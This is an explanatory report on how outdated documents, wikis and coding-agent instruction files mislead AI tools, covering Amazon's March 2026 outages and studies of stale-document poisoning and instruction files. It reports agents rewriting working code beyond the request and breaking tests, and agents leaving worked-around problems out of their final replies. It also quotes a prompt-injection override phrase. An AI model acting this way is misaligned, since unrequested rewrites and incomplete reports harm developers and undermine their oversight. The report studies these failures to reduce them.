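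The firms may also actually forget at different rates. Benkard notes that aircraft, ships and franchises all depend on manual work and have fairly high turnover, and he doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. Turnover can hurt even where each remaining worker is as skilled as before. *Manufacturing productivity with worker turnover* (Moon, Bergemann and colleagues, 2023) found that turnover made coordination harder in a consumer electronics supply chain.

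Data on a whole firm can't separate people who leave from people who get rusty. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, managed to do so with records of ambulance crews who treated injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, because they could link each run to individual paramedics. They use λ only for the experience of people who stay, and add a second rate, γ, for how much of the leavers' experience the firm keeps. If a newcomer's recent experience is worth as much as a veteran's, turnover accounts for this share of the loss:

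(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose that from one period to the next, the people who stay keep 98 percent of their experience, and the firm keeps 94 percent of what the leavers knew. Turnover then causes 0.04/0.06, or two-thirds, of the forgetting, twice as much as fading skill. These percentages are invented, but David and Brachet found the same two-to-one ratio.

Skills do fade in people who stay. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a 1989 laboratory study, paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then came back up to 114 days later. How much they had learned and the length of their break explained 71 percent of the variation in how much they forgot.

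A firm's knowledge can also lose value without anyone forgetting it. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting reduced the gains. The University of Illinois's summary of the research lists new technology and worse raw materials as causes, along with staff turnover. A worker may remember how to set a machine for last year's steel, but the setting is wrong for this year's. In the model, this lowers λ, as a resignation does.

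### Text that stays after it stops being true

An agent's knowledge mostly doesn't fade gradually. The notes it saves from a task will contain the same words in ten years unless someone edits or deletes them, and whatever it doesn't write down is gone when the session ends. In the model, λ is 1 for saved text and 0 for everything else.

But the world still changes. As an illustration, suppose 2 percent of a company's correct documents become outdated each month and nobody corrects any of them. After t months, the outdated share is:

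1 − 0.98^t

That is 22 percent after one year and 38 percent after two. The 2 percent figure is hypothetical, but researchers have measured the share of outdated content in coding agents' instruction files.

Adding new documents helps less than one might expect. Suppose the company starts with an empty wiki and adds 100 correct documents a month. The number still correct follows the same equation as a shipyard's experience, with a λ of 0.98, so it can never exceed 100/0.02, or 5,000, while the total keeps growing. After ten years the wiki contains 12,000 documents, of which about 4,560 are still correct and 7,440, or 62 percent, are outdated. A shipyard with the same λ would have lost its old experience, but the wiki still has every page, and a search can return any of them.

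The damage is also harder to see. Economists could estimate forgetting because people who are out of practice take longer, and the extra hours appear in the firm's accounts. An agent works as fast with an outdated rule as with the current one, so its costs do not rise, and the company will notice the error only if someone checks its answers against the facts.

Knowledge did not spread between pizza stores with different owners, but a company can give every agent access to the same wiki on the first day. All the agents then get any outdated rules in it along with the useful techniques.

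The share of wrong answers can differ from the share of outdated documents, because employees use some documents more than others. They probably ask about prices far more often than about the company's history, and a price list may last a month while a history page may stay correct for decades. More than 38 percent of the answers could then be wrong after two years. The share could be far lower if somebody regularly corrects the few pages that everyone uses.

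## Outdated documents: the Amazon wiki incident and tests of retrieval

An outdated internal page contributed to a failure of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. In a public statement, Amazon said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The statement does not identify the page, the advice or the change the engineer made.

Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blamed a mistake by an engineering team, and its own systems for letting that mistake affect more of the site than it should have. The AI tool supplied the advice, but an engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old page directly. Amazon seems to use "cause" to mean the weakness it most needed to fix. Any account of how the mistake happened still has to include the tool.

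### The first week of March

In the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) cites a Financial Times count of four severe incidents in one week. Press reports give details of two of them.

On Monday, March 2, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The failure involved about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide, according to internal documents described by Business Insider, whose figures NDTV repeats. According to the documents, Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, contributed to the failure.

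On Thursday, March 5, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders, more than fifty times as many as it lost on Monday. According to the documents, someone had released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Amazon's explanation at the time, "a software code deployment".

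The outdated wiki was probably involved in the Monday failure. This is an inference, because Amazon's statement doesn't date the wiki incident or name the tool. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and Business Insider's documents link Q to March 2. If both accounts are right, they describe the same event. Even then, the outdated page wouldn't account for all 120,000 lost orders, because Q was only part of the reported cause.

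The wider role of AI is in dispute. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents citing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting where managers were to discuss the outages. Amazon replies that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The two accounts partly cover different periods, since the documents described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025 and Amazon's reply covers incidents from about one week.

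### Amazon's 90-day rules

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. According to NDTV's summary of Business Insider's report, the rules would last 90 days and cover about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers needed two reviewers for each change, and had to record it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules.

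The Financial Times had also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and denies that the incidents involved Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes both the reported rules and these denials. The rules and denials are compatible if the rules cover every change to the 335 systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

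### From the wiki page to the lost orders

Amazon's short description implies at least six steps, and somebody could have stopped the error at any of them.

| Step | What happened, as far as Amazon's statement shows | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The page stayed on the wiki after it had become wrong | An owner who corrects or removes old pages |
| Retrieval | The AI tool found the page | A search that leaves out expired pages |
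| Inference | The tool drew a conclusion from it | A model that checks whether the page still applies |
| Advice | The conclusion reached the engineer | A link to the page, with its date and status |
| Action | The engineer followed the advice | A test, or a reviewer who knows the system |
| Spread | Amazon's systems let the mistake reach many customers | A gradual release that stops when errors rise |

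The word "inferred" in Amazon's statement suggests that the page did not contain the advice and that the tool worked it out from what was there. If so, correcting the page might not have been enough, because a model can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct page.

The tool may also have hidden signs that the page was outdated. An engineer who opens an old wiki page can see the date of its last edit, and may notice a dead link or the name of a colleague who left years ago. If the tool passes on only its conclusion, the engineer doesn't see these signs.

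Amazon's 90-day rules act on the last two steps. Reviewers help only if they test the change or know something that isn't in the wiki. Reviewers who check the change against the same outdated page, or ask the same tool, will probably approve it. Amazon also says it "updated internal guidance", which may mean it corrected the page.

Nobody outside Amazon can rerun the incident, but researchers have tested the retrieval and inference steps by giving models documents known to be outdated.

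### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real cases in which official guidance had changed: 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and medical authorities later withdrew or narrowed the advice to do so.

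The researchers first put each question to a model without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked again with an outdated statement in the context. If the model now got the question wrong, they counted the answer as poisoned. The poisoning rate is:

P = (1/|E|) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ\*]

E is the set of questions the model first got right, ŷᵢ is its answer to question i after reading the outdated statement, and yᵢ\* is the current answer. The bracketed term is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. The document was correct when it was written, and nobody has tampered with it.

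In the main comparison, the researchers asked two small models medical questions. With no instruction about how to treat the document, Llama 3.1 8B changed 16 of 53 correct answers to wrong ones (30 percent), and Qwen2.5 7B changed 19 of 51 (37 percent). When the researchers instructed the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent.

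A model that gives the old answer after such an instruction is arguably doing as it was told. Companies have a good reason to write these instructions, because they want the model to use their documents and not make things up. But the same instructions can also make the model more likely to repeat outdated information.

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, could answer at least 92 percent of the questions in each field without a document. A single outdated statement then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It was probably told to follow the document, as was standard in these tests. It did much better in the other fields, changing 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The samples are small, but a wiki page about a company's computer systems is more like the software and policy questions than the medical ones.

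The other models in these comparisons, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the models companies use now. But larger models were not consistently safer. When instructed to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B changed 91 percent of its correct medical answers, compared with 66 percent for the 8B version, though the 70B version did better on software.

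The test documents were also much simpler than a wiki page. The neutral version was one line with a year and a recommendation. A full page might give the model more reasons for doubt, such as a mention of software the company no longer uses. It might also be more convincing, because it explains the recommendation and gives examples.

The test may understate the problem for companies in one respect. It counts only questions that the model can answer correctly by itself. A model has usually never seen a company's purchasing limit or the settings of its checkout system, so it has no correct answer to compare with the document. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark made from changes to Wikipedia articles, found that models often gave confident wrong answers when a search returned only an outdated passage. They were more likely to admit that they didn't know when the search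 returned neither the old nor the current fact.

Models that trusted documents less would also benefit less from accurate ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B got 36 of the medical questions wrong without help, but answered 35 of those correctly when given an up-to-date document.

### A document's date and its period of validity

A document's date is when somebody wrote it, which can differ from its period of validity, the time during which what it says applies. Of the three purchasing memos, the March memo set a $5,000 limit that applied from March to June and has applied again since September. The $10,000 limit in the June memo applied only from June to September. In October the older memo is therefore the valid one, which the dates on those two memos don't show.

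To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases with a clear date on which the old guidance stopped applying. They gave the model the same old statement, question and answer options twice, changing only the date of the question from a time when the guidance was valid to a time when it was not. A model that uses the dates properly should choose the old answer at the earlier date and the new answer at the later one.

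The researchers measured the difference:

G = R(valid) − R(outdated)

R is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer. A perfect model scores 100 points, and one that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers repeated the test with the expiry date stated in a sentence, and again with it in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
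|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information, not just poor reasoning. A model given only the dates of the guideline and the question, such as 2019 and 2024, can't tell from them whether the guideline changed in between, so it has to know about the change from its training. A model that is also given the date the guideline stopped being valid only has to check whether the question came later.

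Tests on the internals of the two large models support this. On 20 questions per model, the researchers took the model's internal numbers for a date when the guidance was valid and copied them into a run with a later date. This moved the answer strongly back toward the old guidance, while copying the numbers from around the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the same parts of the model handled ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the model seems to treat a stated end date as a simple comparison.

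A company can therefore make the task much easier by recording when each rule stops applying. This is hard because people writing a rule usually don't know when it will end. Whoever issued the September memo would have had to go back and add the end date to the June memo.

Recording the end date also isn't enough if the agent has to find it and realize that it matters. Agents almost never correctly answered Gruenbaum and colleagues' question about three renewal offers, even though each offer stated the last day its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which are far stronger than those in the validity test. Ahmed and colleagues put the end date directly in front of the model and offered two possible answers, while Gruenbaum and colleagues' agents had to search thousands of records first.

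Recognizing that a document is outdated also does not guarantee that a model will ignore it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the 87 outdated medical statements, it correctly labeled every one as superseded. But it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current statements, so it was not a reliable judge. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong. That prompt did not include the model's classification of the document. A system that asks a model to check its sources needs to pass the result on to the step that writes the answer.

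### When a search returns both versions

A search often returns the current page along with the old one. Ouyang and colleagues tested how models handle this, using 10,000 questions from a set of 96,124. They gave the models the current date and each document's last-modified date, and told them to prefer the most current information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1.

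Llama 3.1 70B scored 88 percent when given one useful passage and six irrelevant ones. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one reduced the score to 64 percent. In the same test, the model scored 75 percent when the newest passage came first and 51 percent when the oldest did.

Newer models seem to handle outdated documents better. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini lost only 6.3 percentage points when given outdated documents along with the current one. Neither the number of outdated documents nor the position of the current one made a significant difference.

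The models in this study relied heavily on dates and sources. When the researchers hid the web addresses, accuracy fell by about 9 points. On the public web, an address can help a model choose between an official site and an old news story. An address helps less inside a company, where the old and new pages may be in the same wiki.

This reliance on dates is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that dates alone changed little. A model that sees two conflicting documents can use their dates to pick the newer one, but it can't tell from the date on a single document whether a replacement exists. Picking the newer document is a good rule for most wiki pages, but it gives the wrong limit with the March and June memos.

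A model can rely on an outdated document even when it also has the current one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that had both the latest statement and an obsolete one in their context. The obsolete statement did more harm than an unrelated one of the same length, and whenever it turned a right answer wrong, the model had chosen the outdated value. However, many of the obsolete values matched familiar facts about the world, while the researchers had invented the updates, so the models may have preferred the old values because they knew them from training, not because they were old. An internal wiki rarely contains such familiar facts, so the effect there could be smaller.

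### Removing outdated pages from the search results

Developers can also try to stop the outdated page at the retrieval step. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, which is software that reorders search results before the model sees them. Theirs scores each document as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains explicit language about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

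The researchers gave the search one current and two outdated documents per question. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but it only lowered the rates from 61–70 percent to 53–61 percent.

The gain also mostly disappeared when documents had no dates, and when the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document. Dates on a company wiki can easily be misleading, because fixing a spelling mistake on an old page may give it a new "last edited" date. The purchasing memos would cause trouble even with correct dates. All three are from the same year, so this re-ranker would score them as equally recent. If it used months, it would rank the June memo above the March memo, although the March limit is the one in force.

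Favoring recent documents can also remove good ones. When Ouyang and colleagues ran an ordinary search, the top five results included a document with the correct answer for 87 percent of the questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. When they marked down older documents, the figures fell to 70 and 50 percent, which means the search missed the correct answer more than twice as often as before. Many old pages are still right, and marking down documents by age lowers their ranking too.

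*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes MemStrata, a system that tracks whether a fact has been replaced instead of how old it is. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "purchasing limit", "is" and "$5,000". When a newer statement gives a different object for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old fact. The system keeps retired facts in a record with two timelines, which normally means one for when a fact was true and another for when the system learned it. An auditor could still look up which limit applied in August.

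In its developer's own tests, MemStrata correctly answered 95 to 100 percent of questions about changing facts, compared with 20 to 47 percent for ordinary retrieval. The tests covered changes to code, settings and software versions, where a new value usually replaces an old one. The September memo doesn't fit this pattern, because it withdraws the June change without stating a limit. A person or a language model would first have to work out that the limit is $5,000 again, and could get it wrong.

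Search filters also don't help with instruction files, because agents don't search for those.

### Checking the result

An error that gets past retrieval and inference can still do little harm if somebody checks the result. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested this with agents that had used a service in an earlier task, before the service changed. Their outdated knowledge was still in their context when they started the final task. They succeeded 46 percent of the time when complete documentation was available.

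A notice with the date of the update and a pointer to the documentation raised this only to 50 percent. A standing instruction to check the documentation before making a change lowered it to 29 percent. The agents followed that instruction in the earlier task but almost never in the final one, where it would have helped, apparently because they had just done the same thing successfully.

The most effective addition was an instruction to read back what the service had stored, compare it with the request and correct any difference before reporting the task as done. It raised success to 91 percent. When the documentation did not contain the answer, the same instruction still raised success from 23 to 69 percent, whereas telling the agents to search the documentation barely helped.

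This check worked without anyone knowing which piece of information was out of date. At Amazon, the equivalent would be to release a change to a small share of customers, compare the delivery times they see with the correct ones, and continue the release only if they match. The agents in the experiment could correct a mistake before anyone relied on it, whereas a few Amazon customers would still see wrong delivery times before the check caught the error, though probably far fewer than on March 2.

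## Outdated instruction files: experiments with coding agents

A coding agent receives its instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, in every session, even if the file is outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that reports progress with Python's print command and notes this in the file. The team later switches all its code to logging, a more structured way to record messages, but leaves the old note in place. Every agent that works on the project after that receives a file that contradicts the code.

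### How instruction files age

A repository stores a project's current code along with its earlier versions. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used those earlier versions to look for outdated references in the instruction files of 356 public repositories. Their software picked out the names of functions, files and other parts of the code from each instruction file, and flagged any name that was in the code when the file was new but had since disappeared. It flagged at least one name in 82 repositories (23.0 percent). One file, for example, still mentioned a function called runDAGs, which the developers had apparently renamed.

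The 23 percent figure is rough. One of the researchers checked 50 flags by hand and judged only 32 to be genuine, partly because the software mistook ordinary words for names. The software also missed any name that developers had added to a file after its first version. Treude and Baltes treat the figure as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is. The affected repositories typically had one flag each, and the software flagged only 1.3 percent of the 18,048 names it could check.

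Companies seem to revisit instruction files rarely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies. About half contained files that configure AI tools, and 73.8 percent of those files never changed after someone added them. But the records cover only about 14 months, and a file that nobody has edited may still be correct.

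Open-source developers edit their files more often. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files and found that, depending on the tool, developers had changed 59 to 67 percent of them more than once. Most of these edits added text. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any, so developers can edit a file regularly and still leave old instructions in place.

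*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) has the best measurements of how instruction files age. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where a file or folder is, from 3,346 open-source projects, and estimated that 2.2 percent were wrong. They also followed correct statements over time and found that about 1 percent became outdated each month, half the hypothetical rate in the earlier company wiki example. Developers corrected or removed 61 percent of the outdated statements, mostly in the same update that moved the code. The rest had typically been wrong for two months when the study ended.

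A typical project in the study had nine such statements. At these rates, about one of them would become outdated each year, with roughly a 40 percent chance that nobody fixes it promptly. The yearly figure is uncertain because Ghimire and Damian followed the statements for a median of only 1.7 months.

Wrong file locations are also easy to notice, since anyone who tries to open the file gets an error. None of these studies measured how often lines about conventions, such as the one about print, become outdated.

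### When the file and the code disagree

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written coding standard and working code that contradicted it. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard wherever the two conflicted, even when the standard required the worse practice. For example, some calculated money with decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

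The researchers then found that agents given a correct standard chose the better practice every time. Agents given no standard picked it up from the code 33 percent of the time, and agents given an outdated standard that required the worse practice never chose the better one. An outdated standard was therefore worse than none. The study did not establish why agents followed the document over the code.

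Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to try to answer that question. Each had working code, tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. The instruction file always specified one convention and the existing code used the other. There were 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the file specified one convention in some projects and the other convention in others, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, could not explain the results.

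The experiments tested two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice with the outdated file alone and twice with a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, for a total of 320 runs. The added sentence told the agent that when documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency in its final reply.

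Without the sentence, 649 of the agents' 720 choices (90.1 percent) followed the outdated file, 4.2 percent followed the code, and the rest matched neither.

| | Claude Code, file only | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, file only | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
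| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, but 86 percent of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Claude Code usually went against the file on only two kinds of choice, how to store money and how to handle configuration.

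Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict between the instruction file and the code, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. In these runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. In one project, the agent replaced a defined list of columns with plain text values, as the file specified, and other code could no longer find the list. After each run, Xu and Wu restored and ran the project's original tests, so that a failure would show even if the agent had changed its copy. The tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites.

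The extra sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent and stopped the rewrites, without anyone having to find the outdated lines first.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, after a statement that the model must follow it exactly. Codex CLI also puts the file in a user message and labels it as instructions. The existing code arrives later, as the output of a tool that opens files.

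Developers train models to give some of these sources priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which introduced the idea, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Without a ranking, a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions" could take control of an agent, an attack called prompt injection.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking that OpenAI uses in training. System messages come first, then messages from the developer of the application, then the user's, and finally tool output. The researchers write the rule as follows:

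Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model starts with all possible responses and works down the ranking of sources, keeping only the responses each source allows. It ignores any lower source that would leave no responses. Training GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between sources raised its average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

If the file allows only print and the model treats the existing code as requiring logging, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the code, which ranks lower. Xu and Wu's sentence changes this by giving the model a second instruction of similar rank that specifically covers this kind of conflict.

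The experiment supports part of this explanation. Claude Code's reports show that it had seen the conflict, so its choices were not simply oversights. Adding a statement about which source takes precedence reversed the outcome, even though the outdated file was identical in both conditions. Claude Code's forceful introduction wasn't necessary for an agent to follow the file, since Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file even more often.

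But the experiment doesn't show that the ranking of tool output is responsible. The training concerns instructions, and code that uses logging isn't an instruction. Perhaps agents follow an explicit request over an example, as a new employee might. That would also explain why an explicit request to follow the code worked. A better test would move the line about print to an ordinary document that the agent has to open with the same tool as the code. If agents still followed the line, its rank could not be the reason.

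The ranking also allows exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tool output has no authority of its own, but a higher-ranking instruction can grant it some. Xu and Wu's sentence roughly grants such authority to the conventions in the code. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction also doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken. A model that recognized the line about print as outdated would therefore have grounds to ignore it, although a conflict alone doesn't show which source is outdated.

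### If the code is what is wrong

Xu and Wu tested only projects in which they had defined the instruction file as outdated. In some of these, the file specified logging while the code used print. In a real project like that, the team might have decided to switch to logging but not yet changed the old code. Following the file would then be correct, and the extra sentence would make the agent add more of the print calls the team wants to remove.

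Ghimire and Damian show that this situation is fairly common. Besides locations, they checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules (18 percent) on the day someone wrote them. Most of the code that broke the rules was older than the project's first instruction file.

In one file, for example, the team told agents not to use Material UI, a library of ready-made buttons and menus, because it was removing the library. The code used Material UI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule, and in 74 places by the end of the study. An agent that follows the code over the file could take those 74 uses as the current convention and add another.

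The second half of Xu and Wu's sentence offers some protection, because the agent would report the conflict and a reviewer could catch the mistake. But without the sentence, the agent would probably have followed the rule.

Xu and Wu also suggest that model developers train models to distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, whereas "We use print for progress messages" is a description that a model can check against the code. The line about Material UI doesn't fit this division well, because a mismatch with the code means that the work is unfinished, not that the line is wrong. Ghimire and Damian recommend that such lines state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A sentence that gives the code precedence except where the file describes a planned change might handle both cases, though neither study tested one.

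### An outdated test command

Instruction files also contain commands and locations, which can fail differently from conventions. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real lines that had become outdated in active projects. One gave a test command, one the location of some code, and one described how to add a component.

The test command comes from pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs. Its instruction file tells agents to run the tests in the folder tests/ifds. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to tests/analysis/ifds, but they left the old command in the file through two later edits.

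In one example, the researchers put a small bug into pyflow by reversing a condition, which made one test fail. They asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, to fix it. The agent found, read and corrected the faulty code in three tool calls (uses of a tool such as search or file editing). It then ran the command from the file to check the fix.

The old folder no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and ended with an error. But the agent had passed the output through tail, a program that shows only the last few lines, and the computer reported the whole command as a success because tail had worked. The output still showed that no tests had run, and the agent made two more attempts before it tested the correction properly.

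The agent needed one call to check its work when the file contained an up-to-date command, and two when the researchers deleted the command. The corrected code passed the original tests in all three cases, so someone who looked only at the result would have seen no difference.

The full experiment had 732 runs. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, worked on 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or deleted.

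| Outdated line | Runs that used the old location: line left in place | Line corrected | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The effect of an outdated line depended mostly on the task. Every correction in pyflow ends with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the command. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the tasks in cog required the file that the outdated line mentioned, and no agent looked for it.

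The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but their first check often didn't test the fix. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated test command, the first test run after the fix included no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

Agents used an old location in 133 runs and found the current one in 130 of them, usually within a few calls. They mentioned the outdated line to the user in only 21. No agent recommended correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The researchers had asked only for a bug fix, so these results show only what agents do by default. In some runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file and said it had left them alone because they were unrelated to the bug.

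### What one outdated line costs

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an outdated line as documentation debt. The principal is the cost of correcting the line, and the interest is the extra work that agents do until someone corrects it. The interest grows with use:

extra tool calls = runs × share of runs that use the line × extra calls each time

With the outdated test command, Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. If 500 runs each needed two extra calls, a one-line edit would have avoided 1,000 calls. Even if an agent needed ten calls to find and correct the line, the edit would save that many within five runs. If only a tenth of the runs used the tests, there would be 100 extra calls in total, and the edit would take 50 runs to save the ten calls it required.

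The estimate of two calls is uncertain. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a clear difference. Even 1,000 extra calls may cost a company little.

The empty checks probably matter more. At Sonnet's rate, the first check of a correction would test nothing in about 240 of 500 runs. Sonnet always noticed and ran real tests later, but 2 of the 38 Haiku runs that used the old folder ended without doing so. The extra calls and missing checks both come from a single outdated line, and a company that records only the number of fixed bugs would see neither.

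Deleting the line is less useful than correcting it. Without any test command, Sonnet used 7.8 calls, the same as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even after the researchers removed every mention of it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that having no standard was better than having a bad one, but a correct standard was again much better than either.

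Deleting whole instruction files could also lose something valuable. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that after open-source projects adopted coding agents, code complexity rose by 53 percent in projects without AI configuration files and by 27 percent in projects with them. More disciplined teams may be more likely to write such files, however, so the files may not account for the whole difference.

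### Damage or wasted effort

Following an outdated line in an instruction file damaged the agent's result in Xu and Wu's experiment, but mostly wasted effort in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment. Both studies tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

An outdated line in an instruction file is most likely to cause damage when the old way still works. If the file tells an agent to use print in a project that now uses logging, the new feature runs and the tests pass. The agent has no reason to try something else, so the wrong convention stays in the finished code. When the file points to a folder that has moved, the agent gets an error or an empty result, so it has a reason to search for the new location.

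The same is true of information that becomes outdated during a session. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of at least $100, and someone then lowers the minimum to $50. The agent wrongly says a $60 order doesn't qualify, without triggering an error.

The pyflow command falls in between. It failed but appeared to succeed, and the agent recovered only because it read the output. Codex CLI's rewrites broke working code, and the original tests revealed it. A company that runs those tests before accepting an agent's work would lose time on these rewrites but would not release them.

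Agents also report some conflicts to users more often than others. Claude Code reported nearly every disagreement over conventions, but agents mentioned an outdated command or folder in only 21 of 133 runs. Sonnet named the old test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report identified the faulty function. In those runs, it usually found the problem while checking its fix. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. Agents may leave out problems they have already worked around by the time they write the final reply.

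The purchasing rule could fail in either way. Suppose an agent's instruction file still lists the June limit of $10,000. The agent places a $9,000 order without a director's signature, the supplier accepts it, and the agent gets no error. If the file instead lists an old address for the order form, the agent gets an error and looks for the new form. The company could make the first mistake as visible as the second by having the ordering system reject any unsigned order above $5,000.

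## Knowledge distorted by summaries: the Columbia accident and agent memory systems

Staff usually report their conclusions and leave out most of the evidence. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. For example, if a buyer sees a new supplier make three small deliveries on time, the buyer may report only that the supplier is reliable. The purchasing manager never learns about the three small deliveries, and so can't judge whether the conclusion holds for an order 400 times as large.

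Organizations can't do without summaries, because managers have no time to repeat their staff's work. A summary becomes dangerous when its conclusion sounds more certain than the evidence supports.

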